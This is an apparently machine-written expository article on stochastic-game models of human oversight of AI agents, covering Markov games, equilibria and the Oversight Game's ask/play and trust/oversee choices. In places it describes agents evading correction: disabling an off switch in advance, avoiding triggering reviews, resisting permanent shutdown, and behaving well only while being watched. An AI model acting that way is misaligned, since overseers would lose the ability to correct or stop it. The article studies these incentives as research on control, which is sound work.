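# Stochastic game models of human oversight of AI agents

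## Stochastic games: states, joint actions, payoffs and equilibrium

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of two or more players who act repeatedly in a world that changes with what they do. At each step, the players' actions together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Economists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists use these games, and AI safety researchers use them to model human oversight. In these models, one player is the overseer, a person (or a stand-in for one) who may review or correct an AI system. The other is the agent, the AI system itself, which might run commands on a company's servers or buy goods using a customer's account. An overseer rarely has time to check every step, so researchers use the game to work out precisely whether the agent has any reason to ask for a check and whether the overseer has any reason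 to make one.

### From one decision-maker to two

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a stochastic game with a single decision-maker. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that state s′ comes next, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the decision-maker looks for one that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Ding (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that with finitely many states and actions, at least one best policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

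An MDP can represent an overseer only as part of the environment, for instance as a fixed probability that somebody reads a request. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that the transitions and rewards of an MDP do not depend on the decision-maker's policy, and that deployment breaks this assumption because people watch a deployed system and adapt to it. In one of their examples, senior doctors in a radiology department are out of practice at reading scans unaided, so they catch fewer of the errors that the AI also misses. The chance of a correction then depends on how the AI has behaved, so a fixed probability is the wrong way to model the doctor.

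A policy trained with a single-agent method can do well against fixed opponents and still lose to one trained to beat it. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) trained players of a two-player soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. One player trained against a copy of itself using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method designed for MDPs. It won 99.5% of its completed games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the Q-learning player won none of those games. Another player, whose training allowed for an opponent's best reply, still won 37.5% against its own challenger. Soccer is pure competition, which oversight usually is not, but a deployed agent can fairly be described as a frozen policy facing people who learn its habits.

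Each player's best policy depends on the other's policy. If the overseer approves every request, asking only delays the agent. If the agent never asks, an overseer who waits for requests wastes time.

### The two-player game

A two-player stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is a list of seven things:

G = (S, Aₐ, Aₒ, Rₐ, Rₒ, P, γ)

The subscripts a and o stand for the agent and the overseer. S is the set of states. Aₐ and Aₒ are the sets of actions open to each player, and a joint action (a, o) contains one action from each set. Rₐ(s, a, o) and Rₒ(s, a, o) are the payoff functions, so each player's payoff can depend on the other's action. The transition function P(s′ | s, a, o) gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the players take joint action (a, o) in state s. Both players have the same discount factor γ.

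In the basic version, the players move at the same time. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses an action in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* treats turn-based games as a subclass of simultaneous games, and MDPs as a narrower case still. An overseer who sees a request before deciding whether to review it is playing a turn-based game.

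A stationary policy πₐ gives the probability of each of the agent's actions in each state, and πₒ does the same for the overseer. More general policies can also use the history of play. The value of a pair of policies to the agent, starting from state s, is

Vₐ(s; πₐ, πₒ) = E[ Rₐ(s₀, a₀, o₀) + γ Rₐ(s₁, a₁, o₁) + γ² Rₐ(s₂, a₂, o₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

where E is the average over the players' random choices and the random transitions. The overseer's value Vₒ has the same form with Rₒ in place of Rₐ. Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. The value of a state equals the expected payoff now plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which gives one linear equation per state, and Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, shows that these equations always have exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

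A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In symbols, Vₐ(s; πₐ, πₒ) ≥ Vₐ(s; πₐ′, πₒ) for every state s and every alternative πₐ′, and the matching inequality holds for the overseer.

### A game worked by hand

Suppose an agent maintains a server, and the game has two states, working and stopped. The stopped state is absorbing, which *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) defines as a state the game never leaves, whatever the players choose. Both players' payoffs there are zero. In the working state, each player has two actions, named as in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). The agent either runs its next command alone (play) or requests review (ask). The overseer either lets the command pass (trust) or reviews it (oversee). A review takes place only if the agent asks and the overseer oversees.

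The numbers in this example are invented. An unreviewed command gives each player a payoff of 1, averaged over good and bad commands. A reviewed command gives each player 3, because the overseer catches mistakes. Asking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 and overseeing lowers the overseer's by 0.4, whether or not a review results. One review in four ends with the overseer permanently shutting the system down. The discount factor is 0.8.

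Now fix a pair of policies: the agent always asks, and the overseer tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between trust and oversee. The agent receives 0.8 on heads (trust) and 2.8 on tails (oversee), an average of 1.8. The overseer receives 1 or 2.6, which also averages 1.8. Shutdown follows with probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛, so the system is still working at the next step with probability ⅞. Writing V for the value of the working state, and remembering that the stopped state is worth 0,

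V = 1.8 + 0.8 × (⅞ × V + ⅛ × 0) = 1.8 + 0.7V,

so 0.3V = 1.8 and V = 6 for each player. The same calculation covers the pairs in which both players do the same thing at every step. Each value is the payoff per step divided by 1 − 0.8 × (chance of still working).

| Joint action, repeated | Payoff per step (agent, overseer) | Chance of still working | Value (agent, overseer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| play, trust | 1, 1 | 1 | 5, 5 |
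| play, oversee | 1, 0.6 | 1 | 5, 3 |
| ask, trust | 0.8, 1 | 1 | 4, 5 |
| ask, oversee | 2.8, 2.6 | ¾ | 7, 6.5 |

The coin-tossing pair is not an equilibrium, because the overseer could raise its payoff from 6 to 6.5 by always overseeing. The pair in which the agent always asks and the overseer always oversees is an equilibrium. Switching to play would lower the agent's payoff from 7 to 5, and switching to trust would lower the overseer's from 6.5 to 5. We don't need to check policies that randomize, because once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic best policy.

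But playing and trusting at every step is also an equilibrium. If the agent starts asking while the overseer trusts, the agent's payoff drops from 5 to 4. If the overseer starts overseeing while the agent plays, the overseer's payoff drops from 5 to 3. In a third equilibrium, the agent asks with probability 0.4 and the overseer oversees with probability 0.2, and each again gets 5. Both players would do better in the equilibrium with review, but neither can reach it by changing strategy alone. So showing that an oversight game has an equilibrium with adequate review does not show that the players will end up in it.

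An equilibrium always exists when the states and actions are finite and γ is below 1. The proof in Farina starts from any pair of stationary policies and computes, for every state and action, what a player would gain by using that action once and then returning to the old policy. It then shifts probability towards the actions that show a gain. This adjustment varies continuously with the policies, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one pair unchanged. At that pair, no one-time switch of action helps either player. Each player faces an MDP once the other's policy is fixed, and a policy in an MDP is optimal if no one-time switch can improve it. Neither player can therefore gain from any other policy, even one that depends on the whole history of play.

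### From Shapley to machine learning

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). He treated two players with exactly opposed payoffs and, according to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, required that play end with probability 1. A discount factor γ has the same effect, since it can be read as the probability that the game continues after each move. Shapley proved that such a game has an equilibrium in stationary policies and gave an iterative method for finding it. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi extended the existence result to any finite number of players with any payoffs. Models of oversight need this extension because overseers and agents seldom have exactly opposed interests.

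Littman's 1994 paper brought the model to AI researchers under the name Markov game, four decades after Shapley. Littman wanted a program that could learn to play a video game called "sumo", and saw that Q-learning would never find a good strategy because a good player must sometimes act at random to fool the opponent. He had thought of his model as a generalisation of the MDP. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recounts learning only later that game theorists called these stochastic games, and that Shapley's results (1953) came before MDPs (1957). An MDP is the special case of a stochastic game in which only one player has a choice.

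The 1994 paper covered only games with opposed payoffs. Littman expected to deal with the general case soon afterwards, but in the retrospective he doubts that it "can be meaningfully solved" at all. The server example illustrates the difficulty: it has several equilibria with different payoffs, so the game has no single value.

### Four kinds of payoff

How hard an oversight game is to analyse depends mostly on how the two payoff functions relate.

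In a team game, the agent and the overseer have identical payoff functions, so Rₐ = Rₒ for every state and joint action. A firm sets up a team game if it trains a coding agent and an automated reviewer on one common score, such as completed tasks minus damage minus review time.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so Rₒ = −Rₐ. A security exercise is zero-sum if the agent gains a point and the reviewer loses a point for every piece of malicious code the agent gets past the reviewer.

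Potential games fall between the two. The players' payoffs may differ, but when one player alone switches action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function shared by both players. The payoffs in the server example have this form at each step, because each player receives the worth of the command minus a penalty for their own choice.

General-sum games place no restriction on the players' payoffs. For example, a hospital might buy an agent that its vendor trained to maximise the number of cases closed, while the hospital's overseer answers for the mistakes. The agent and the overseer both lose if the system shuts down, but their payoffs conflict over how many cases should get a second look.

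### The potential condition over time

For a stochastic game, the potential condition has to hold for values, which cover the whole future, and not just for payoffs at one step. A game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that, for every state s and all policies,

Vₐ(s; πₐ, πₒ) − Vₐ(s; πₐ′, πₒ) = Φ(s; πₐ, πₒ) − Φ(s; πₐ′, πₒ),

and likewise when the overseer alone changes policy. Subtract Φ from the agent's value and call the remainder Uₐ. By the condition, changing πₐ moves Vₐ and Φ by the same amount, so Uₐ stays where it was and can depend only on πₒ. The same argument applies to the overseer, and so

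Vₐ = Φ(s; πₐ, πₒ) + Uₐ(s; πₒ) and Vₒ = Φ(s; πₐ, πₒ) + Uₒ(s; πₐ).

Each player's value is a shared potential Φ plus a term that the player's own policy cannot change. Any pair of policies that maximises Φ is therefore a Nash equilibrium. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that at least one equilibrium is deterministic, and that players approach an equilibrium when each improves its own policy in small steps. But the overseer's extra term Uₒ depends on the agent's policy. An agent can raise Φ, and therefore its own value, while lowering Uₒ by more, so the potential condition alone does not guarantee that a change that benefits the agent also benefits the overseer.

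Every team game is a Markov potential game, with the common value as Φ. Other games can easily fail the condition. Leonardos and colleagues construct a game with two states in which one player receives 2 per step in the first state and the other receives 2 per step in the second. Payoffs within each state don't depend on the players' actions, so each state is trivially a potential game. The actions affect only which state comes next, the players prefer different states, and the game has no deterministic equilibrium.

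The server example is not a Markov potential game either, though this is less obvious. Start with play and trust, and let the players switch one at a time. The agent switches to ask, which changes its value by −1. The overseer then switches to oversee and its value changes by +1.5. The agent returns to play (−2), and the overseer returns to trust (+2). The policies are now back where they began, so if a potential existed, these changes would sum to zero, but they sum to 0.5. This happens because reviews can lead to shutdown, so each player's policy affects how long the system keeps running and therefore how long the other player's costs continue. If reviews never led to shutdown, the joint action would not affect the next state, and the game would satisfy the condition by a result in the same paper. Applying a theorem about Markov potential games to an overseer with an off switch therefore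 requires either checking this condition or giving both players the same payoff.

### Partial observation

The model so far assumes that both players see the state, which a human overseer may not be able to do. In a partially observable stochastic game, each player instead receives a signal, and the two signals may differ. Each player's policy can then depend only on the signals that player has received and the actions it has taken, so the player needs a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Suppose one server in ten is damaged, and the overseer sees a log that looks clean for 90% of sound servers and 30% of damaged ones. After a clean log, the probability of damage is (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 3.6%. This calculation would be enough if the overseer were the only decision-maker. In a game, the agent also receives a signal, and its choice to ask or to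 play may reveal some of that signal, so the overseer's belief also depends on which policy the overseer thinks the agent is following. The agent, in turn, has to guess what the overseer has seen.

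## Writing an oversight arrangement as a game

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy a shared drive. The agent archives or deletes each old file, and an employee is supposed to monitor it. To write this arrangement as a game, a modeller has to specify what the agent and the employee can each do, which action is carried out once both have chosen, what state the drive may be in afterwards, and what each player gains or loses. This description fits several games, and they do not all support the same conclusions about safety.

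### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati first presented the Oversight Game in 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and presented a fuller version at another, ICML, in 2026. They start from an ordinary MDP for the task, with states S, actions A and transition function T, and an agent already trained to act in it. The agent's trained behaviour is a policy σ, called the base policy, which stays fixed throughout. The designer adds a second layer around σ, and the game takes place in that layer.

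In each state, σ proposes an action. The agent then chooses from Aₐ = {play, ask} while the overseer chooses from Aₒ = {trust, oversee}. Archiving and deleting are not among the agent's actions because σ already determines which of them to propose, so the agent can learn only when to submit a proposal for review.

The content of a review is fixed too. The oversight operator, written Over(s, x), takes the current state s and the proposed action x and returns x itself, a different action from A, or the instruction "off". The action that actually runs, e(s, a, o), is

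e(s, a, o) = Over(s, σ(s)) if a = ask and o = oversee,

e(s, a, o) = σ(s) for the other three joint actions.

| | Overseer: trust | Overseer: oversee |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: play** | run σ(s) | run σ(s) |
| **Agent: ask** | run σ(s) | run Over(s, σ(s)) |

The game has the states of the original task plus one absorbing state, off. Its transition function follows from the executed action:

P(s′ | s, a, o) = T(s′ | s, e(s, a, o)) if e(s, a, o) is an action in A,

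P(off | s, a, o) = 1 if e(s, a, o) = off.

Both players receive zero in the off state. The definition does not restrict the payoff functions Rₐ and Rₒ in any other state, so the same rules of play can describe a team or two players with quite different interests.

### From the shared drive to transition probabilities

For the shared drive, take three states: intact, damaged and off. Let σ propose a deletion with probability 0.3 and archiving with probability 0.7, and let half of all deletions destroy a file that somebody still needs. (These numbers are invented.) Because σ chooses at random, the transition probabilities are averages over its proposals. For the three joint actions that leave σ alone,

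P(s′ | s, a, o) = Σₓ σ(x | s) T(s′ | s, x),

which puts the chance of damage at 0.3 × ½ = 0.15. An agent that asks an inattentive employee is exactly as dangerous as one that never asks.

Under ask and oversee, the result depends on the operator. If the employee replaces every deletion with archiving, the probability of damage is 0. If the employee can only switch the system off, and does so whenever a deletion comes up, the probability of damage is also 0, but the system ends up off with probability 0.3.

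| Joint action, starting from intact | Intact | Damaged | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| play, trust | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| play, oversee | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ask, trust | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ask, oversee (replace deletions) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ask, oversee (stop on a deletion) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Real employees miss things, but Over is defined to always return the same output for a given state and proposal, so a modeller who wants a fallible reviewer needs a random operator. If the employee catches and replaces 80% of deletions, the chance of damage under ask and oversee is 0.3 × 0.2 × ½ = 0.03.

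The modeller must also decide whether the players choose before or after they see the proposal. In the Oversight Game, their policies depend only on the state. If the state does not include the pending action, the agent on the shared drive cannot ask only about deletions and must ask about archiving just as often. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same four interface choices but lets both players see the proposal first. The modeller can do the same in the Oversight Game by splitting the state "intact" into "intact, deletion pending" and "intact, archiving pending". An agent that asks only about deletions then needs 70% fewer reviews than one that asks about everything, with no increase in damage.

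### An agent that does not ask

If the agent plays, the overseer's choice has no effect. Overman and Bayati defend this design on the grounds that people cannot monitor every decision in real time and that an agent is of little use for automation unless it will act without permission. These are good reasons not to assume that the overseer can always step in, but they do not show that the overseer never can. An employee who happens to be watching the drive might well stop a deletion that the agent never mentioned. The October 2025 version of the paper calls human intervention "always an immediate possibility", but under the execution rule it is possible only after the agent asks.

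A full override, in which the operator runs whenever the overseer chooses oversee, whether or not the agent has asked, would create a different problem. The agent's choice would then not affect the executed action, and if asking carried any penalty, the agent would have no reason to ask. A partial override avoids this. If an employee who oversees notices and replaces one in five unannounced deletions, the chance of damage under play and oversee falls from 0.15 to 0.12. Asking still matters because it raises the chance of a correction from one in five to certainty.

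A model of an override can also treat the overseer as a rule instead of a player. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds one function to an MDP, P_A(x | π, s), which gives the probability that action x actually runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. For example, a ban on deletions sets the probability of deleting to zero and scales up the rest, so that archiving runs every time. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activations before letting the agent proceed.

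This model can represent evasion that the Oversight Game leaves out. In the Oversight Game, the agent can avoid a review only by choosing play, because σ is fixed and the agent has no action that would disable the overseer. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two kinds of evasion. An agent may steer towards states where the overseer has less control, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance, or it may pick actions, or shape its policy, so as not to trigger a correction. They prove that training methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward can favour evasion, while Q-learning converges to a policy that ignores the corrections. But their model represents the overseer as a fixed function P_A, which has no costs and makes no choices, so it cannot show whether an overseer would find a review worthwhile.

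In many deployed systems, neither player decides when a review happens. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with three stages. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews the rest. The coding agent Claude Code has five permission levels, from asking about everything dangerous to asking about nothing. On the shared drive, an allow rule could cover archiving, and deletions would go to the employee. The agent then has no choice between play and ask. If σ is fixed as well, the employee is the only player left, and the game reduces to an MDP. It becomes a game again if the agent can change what it proposes, for example by moving files to a folder that the system empties every night.

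*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends intervention points that people define in advance. It asks developers to build mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input, and to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A model of that last step has to include the agent's track record in the state. The agent's behaviour today then affects how closely people will check it next month, which gives even a badly motivated agent a reason to behave well for a while.

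### Who chooses first

Choices are simultaneous when neither player knows the other's current choice while making their own, even if they choose at different times. Simultaneous choice suits an employee who decides at the start of the morning how much attention to give the agent. It is a poor description of a permission prompt, because the person sees the agent's request before deciding how to respond.

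The difference can change the outcome. In the server example, playing and trusting at every step was an equilibrium even though both players preferred the equilibrium with review. The equilibrium without review disappears if the overseer sees each request before choosing and responds in its own best interest. After a request, overseeing is worth 2.6 + 0.6V to the overseer and trusting is worth 1 + 0.8V, where V is the overseer's value of a system that is still working. Overseeing is better whenever V is below 8, and V cannot exceed 6.5 in that game, so the overseer reviews every request. The agent can work this out, so it values asking at 2.8 + 0.6W and playing at 1 + 0.8W, where W is the agent's value of a system that is still working. Asking is better whenever W is below 9, and W cannot exceed 7, so the agent always asks.

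An overseer can also move first by committing to a review policy that the agent learns of before choosing. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the overseer as leader and the agent as follower. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a general result by von Stengel and Zamir that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a strategy, possibly a random one, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the server example, if the overseer commits to reviewing every request, the agent asks every time and the overseer gets 6.5, compared with 5 in the two worse equilibria. Committing to any review rate above 20% is enough to make asking worthwhile for the agent. The commitment is hard to keep, and the agent must believe that an employee will continue to review requests even when busy.

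*ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors in a simulated back office, uses yet another order of moves. Without any request from the agent, the system pauses before every action that cannot be undone and shows the supervisor the task, the steps so far and the pending action. The supervisor either lets the agent proceed or replaces the pending action with its own. After a replacement, the agent sees the result and continues alone. The supervisor cannot talk to the agent and may intervene only once per run. To model this as a stochastic game, the state must include whether the supervisor has used its intervention, because the Markov property would otherwise fail.

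### What a stop does, and for how long

In the Oversight Game, shutdown is permanent. On the shared drive, if the employee reviews everything and stops the system at the first deletion, the chance that the system is still running after ten steps is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In Tong's model, a shutdown cancels only the current round, so the same employee would cancel three rounds in ten on average, and the agent would work in the other seven.

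An agent has more to lose by asking if a stop is permanent than if it lasts one round. Suppose each working step is worth 1 to the agent and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that working forever is worth 10. The agent loses all 10 if it is stopped permanently, but only 1 if it is stopped for one round. An agent that values its future work will therefore be much more reluctant to ask when the stop is permanent, even if the proposal and the reviewer are the same.

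One-round shutdown relies on a strong assumption, however. Tong's model is a contextual bandit, meaning that each round starts from a situation that does not depend on what happened before. The players' beliefs carry over between rounds, but damage does not. On the shared drive, a deleted file would in effect be restored by the next round. This assumption is reasonable for a stream of unrelated requests, but not for an agent that works on the same files every day.

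A modeller can also represent temporary stops in a game that still includes lasting damage. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines an operator that turns any policy into an interruptible one. When an interruption signal is on, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with probability θₜ at step t. Otherwise, it follows its own policy. The designer keeps θₜ below 1 at first so that the agent can keep learning what its own policy would achieve, then raises it towards 1 so that interruptions eventually always work.

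*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends that overseers be able to halt a single action or a whole run, including any subtasks the agent has handed to other agents. It also recommends a procedure for resuming the work if the interruption turns out to have been unwarranted. To model resumption, a game needs a paused state as well as the off state. If the shared-drive agent pauses at each deletion and the company restarts it with probability 0.5 at each later step, the agent works 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%, of the time in the long run.

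Correcting an action requires more knowledge than stopping it, because somebody has to know a better action, or at least a harmless one. Overman and Bayati consider two kinds of user. A doctor who uses an AI system for paperwork can check its work and supply the right answer. An amateur programmer with an advanced coding assistant may recognise that it should not delete important files, but not know what code it should write instead. The amateur's correction may amount to "do nothing", which prevents the harm but also halts the task. Tong handles this limitation within the operator by having the overseer pick the action that looks best given the overseer's beliefs, so the overseer's knowledge limits the quality of the correction.

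In the simplest case, the overseer always chooses oversee, the operator can only approve the proposal or switch the system off, and the game ends after one decision. The Oversight Game then has the same moves as the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

| Arrangement | What triggers a review | Order of choices | What a review can do | Length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
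| Overman and Bayati | the agent asks | simultaneous | keep, replace or switch off | permanent |
| Tong | the agent asks | simultaneous, after both see the proposal | keep, replace or switch off | one round |
| Langlois and Everitt | a fixed rule | no second player | change which action runs | depends on the rule |
| *ReplayRCA* | every irreversible action | agent proposes, then supervisor decides | keep, or replace once per run | no stop |
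| Approval gate | rules set in advance | agent proposes, then person decides | approve or refuse | the refused action only |

### One payoff for both players

With the rules of play settled, the modeller still has to say what the players want. Overman and Bayati's main proposal is a team game in which both players receive

R(s, a, o) = −λ · 1[e(s, a, o) is unsafe in s] − c_ask · 1[a = ask] − c_over · 1[o = oversee].

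The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The number λ is a large penalty for running an unsafe action, c_ask is the cost of a request and c_over is the cost of overseeing.

Suppose deletion is the only unsafe action on the shared drive, with λ = 20, c_ask = 0.5 and c_over = 1. Playing and trusting gives an average payoff of −0.3 × 20 = −6 per step. The penalty applies to every deletion, including the half that do no harm, because the formula depends on the action, not its consequences. With an operator that replaces deletions, asking and overseeing at every step gives −1.5. If the state includes the pending action and the players ask and oversee only for deletions, the average payoff rises to 0.3 × (−1.5) = −0.45.

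The overseer loses c_over for choosing oversee even when the agent plays and no review takes place, so play and oversee gives −7, compared with −6 for play and trust. This rule fits if the main expense is keeping somebody at the desk. Tong charges for oversight only when a review happens, which is more natural if the expense lies in reading the proposal. Under Tong's rule, an overseer facing an agent that always plays loses nothing by choosing oversee, and once the overseer does so, the agent gains by asking. Under Overman and Bayati's rule, neither player gains by being the first to leave play and trust, so a team can get stuck there.

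To write down the shared payoff, a designer needs a list of unsafe actions for each state, the two costs and a sufficiently large λ. Because σ already encodes how to do the task, the designer does not need the reward function it learned from, which may be unavailable or too complicated to understand. The layer around σ only decides which proposals to let through, so it must tell unsafe actions from safe ones but does not have to rank the safe ones. For example, the amateur programmer can supply the rule "do not delete important files" without knowing which of two working programs is better.

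The list can still be hard to write. If the state does not record whether anyone still needs a file, the designer has to classify either all deletions as unsafe or none. The list also has to be complete, because an agent that overwrites a file with an empty one would incur no penalty if the list mentions only deletion.

Leaving out the task reward also means that no state is worth more than being off, because every payoff in the formula is zero or negative and the off state's payoff is zero. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the players ask and oversee only when a deletion is pending. If the operator replaces deletions, the drive stays in order indefinitely and the total payoff is −0.45 / 0.1 = −4.5. If the operator switches the system off at the first deletion, the total is −0.45 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about −1.2. A designer who compared the two operators by this payoff alone would choose the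 one that soon ends the work. The players cannot make that choice, because the operator is fixed, but the example shows that the shared payoff measures only safety and the effort of oversight.

### Adding the value of the task

For an experiment with language models, Overman and Bayati did include a reward for finishing the job. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios in which an AI agent uses tools such as email or a smart lock, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into an MDP with about ten states. Claude marked the steps where each risk described by the benchmark's creators would arise, and assigned probabilities and penalties according to severity.

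In one scenario, a user asks the agent to give smart-lock access from 8 PM to everyone invited by email to a party. Most steps are harmless, but two carry a risk. The agent might misread who was invited (probability 0.80), and since the user gave no end time, it might grant access for too long (0.75). Either mistake carries a penalty of 40. The reward is 30 for completing the task, 27 for a cautious partial completion and 6 for halting. Each ask action and each oversee action carries a penalty of 3.

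If the agent always plays and the overseer always trusts, the expected total is 30 − 0.80 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32. If the agent asks and the overseer oversees at every step, the penalties for interaction exceed the reward and the total is about −18. The best plan is to ask and oversee only at the two risky steps. Overman and Bayati put its value at about +21, but they deduct only 6 for interaction, which covers only one review. If 6 is deducted for each review, the plan has a 30% chance of halting after the first one, for a total of 6 − 6 = 0, and a 70% chance of going on to the second. Its value is then between 10.5 and 12.6, still well above the other two plans.

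This version requires much more work from the designer, who must now estimate how likely each mistake is, how bad it would be, and what a finished or half-finished task is worth. The best plan can depend on those estimates. If the two risks were 10% each, always playing and trusting would earn 30 − 4 − 4 = 22 and beat the selective plan.

### Separate payoffs

A shared payoff assumes that the agent minds using up the employee's time as much as the employee does. Overman and Bayati also study a version in which both players suffer the penalty for a violation, but each pays only for their own choices:

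Rₐ(s, a, o) = −λ · 1[e(s, a, o) is unsafe in s] − c_ask · 1[a = ask],

Rₒ(s, a, o) = −λ · 1[e(s, a, o) is unsafe in s] − c_over · 1[o = oversee].

Their experiment with these payoffs also included a small penalty per step for both players, and the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking. With the numbers from the shared drive, the payoffs per step are as follows.

| Joint action | Shared payoff | Private costs (agent, overseer) |
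|---|---|---|
| play, trust | −6 | −6, −6 |
| play, oversee | −7 | −6, −7 |
| ask, trust | −6.5 | −6.5, −6 |
| ask, oversee (replace deletions) | −1.5 | −0.5, −1 |

The designer again needs the list of unsafe actions but no task reward. The costs are harder to obtain. The designer can train the agent on any payoff function Rₐ, but if the overseer is a real person, the designer can only estimate their Rₒ. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of files processed may care about violations much less than the formula assumes. With private costs, the game is also no longer a team game, and as in the server example, the potential condition can hold at each step and still fail over time. Overman and Bayati treat the game as a team game with bounded private disturbances and prove a weaker guarantee for it.

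They also analyse a strict-shutdown version, in which a request has only two possible results. With probability p the proposed action runs, and with probability q = 1 − p the system switches off permanently. Nobody ever substitutes a better action. Let Wₐ and Wₒ be the values that the agent and the overseer place on running the proposed action and carrying on. Playing gives them Wₐ and Wₒ. Asking gives them

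pWₐ for the agent and pWₒ − c_ask for the overseer.

In the strict-shutdown version, only the overseer bears the cost of a request. In the version with private costs, only the agent bears it, and in the team game it reduces both players' payoffs. If c_ask stands for the effort of being interrupted, it is most natural for the overseer to bear it, as in the strict-shutdown version. Overman and Bayati also mention in their plain-language summary for ICML that a person who receives too many requests stops giving useful answers. None of the three versions captures this effect. To include it, the model would need a state variable for the overseer's attention and an operator that gets worse as attention runs out.

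The strict-shutdown version assumes that Wₒ is at least as large as Wₐ in every state. Suppose that a deletion is pending, p is 0.4, c_ask is 0.5, and carrying on is worth 5 to the agent and 8 to the overseer. Playing raises the agent's value from 2 to 5 and the overseer's from 2.7 to 8, so both prefer it. If carrying on is instead worth −8 to the overseer, because the file matters, the agent still gains 3 by playing, but the overseer's value falls from −3.7 to −8. The condition excludes this second case because Wₒ is negative whenever the overseer would rather stop than carry on, so Wₐ must be negative too and the agent also prefers stopping. The condition therefore rules out agents that are more eager to proceed than their overseers, and those are the agents for which an off switch is most needed.

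To check the condition, a designer would have to know how both players value the future in every state, including what the agent gains from the task. The shared payoff avoids that requirement by prescribing the agent's goals, but it helps only if training gives the agent those goals. Auditing games add a direct gain to the agent from a violation, which all of these payoff functions leave out.

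## What can be proved when overseer and agent share an objective

Overman and Bayati prove five theorems about the Oversight Game. Theorems 1 and 4 compare what an agent gains by no longer asking for review with what the overseer gains. Theorems 2, 3 and 5 concern the team game, in which an unsafe action reduces both players' payoffs by a penalty λ, and asking and overseeing also reduce both payoffs. Each proof takes only a few lines because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions, so the assumptions are what need checking.

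### One switch from ask to play

Pick a state s and compare two policies for the agent that differ only there: one asks at s and the other plays. The overseer's policy stays the same. Write ΔVₐ and ΔVₒ for the changes in the two players' values at s when the agent switches from ask to play. Theorem 1 is that, in a Markov potential game that meets one further condition,

if ΔVₐ ≥ 0, then ΔVₒ ≥ 0.

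In other words, if the agent benefits from acting alone, the overseer does not lose by it.

The further condition is the ask-burden assumption. In a potential game, the overseer's value is Φ + Uₒ, where Φ is the shared potential and Uₒ depends only on the agent's policy. The assumption is that Uₒ does not fall when the agent switches from *ask* to *play* (ΔUₒ ≥ 0). It excludes overseers who benefit from the requests themselves.

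For the proof, recall that the agent's value is Φ + Uₐ and that the agent's own policy cannot change Uₐ. So

ΔVₐ = ΔΦ and ΔVₒ = ΔΦ + ΔUₒ.

If the agent does not lose, ΔΦ is at least zero. By the ask-burden assumption, ΔUₒ is also at least zero, and hence so is ΔVₒ.

The guarantee requires the ask-burden assumption as well as the potential condition. Suppose each request teaches an employee something worth 4 to them and nothing to the agent, and asking lowers each player's payoff by 1. This one-step game has a potential, but when the agent stops asking, it gains 1 and the employee loses 3. In the abstract of their 2025 workshop paper, Overman and Bayati state the guarantee "under a structural assumption on the human's value". They omit this qualification from the later abstract, so readers could take the guarantee to cover every potential game.

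A potential game can include states in which the players' payoffs are completely opposed. Leonardos and colleagues construct an example in which, one step after such a state, each player receives the payoff the other just received, scaled up to cancel the discount. Both players therefore receive the same discounted total over the two steps.

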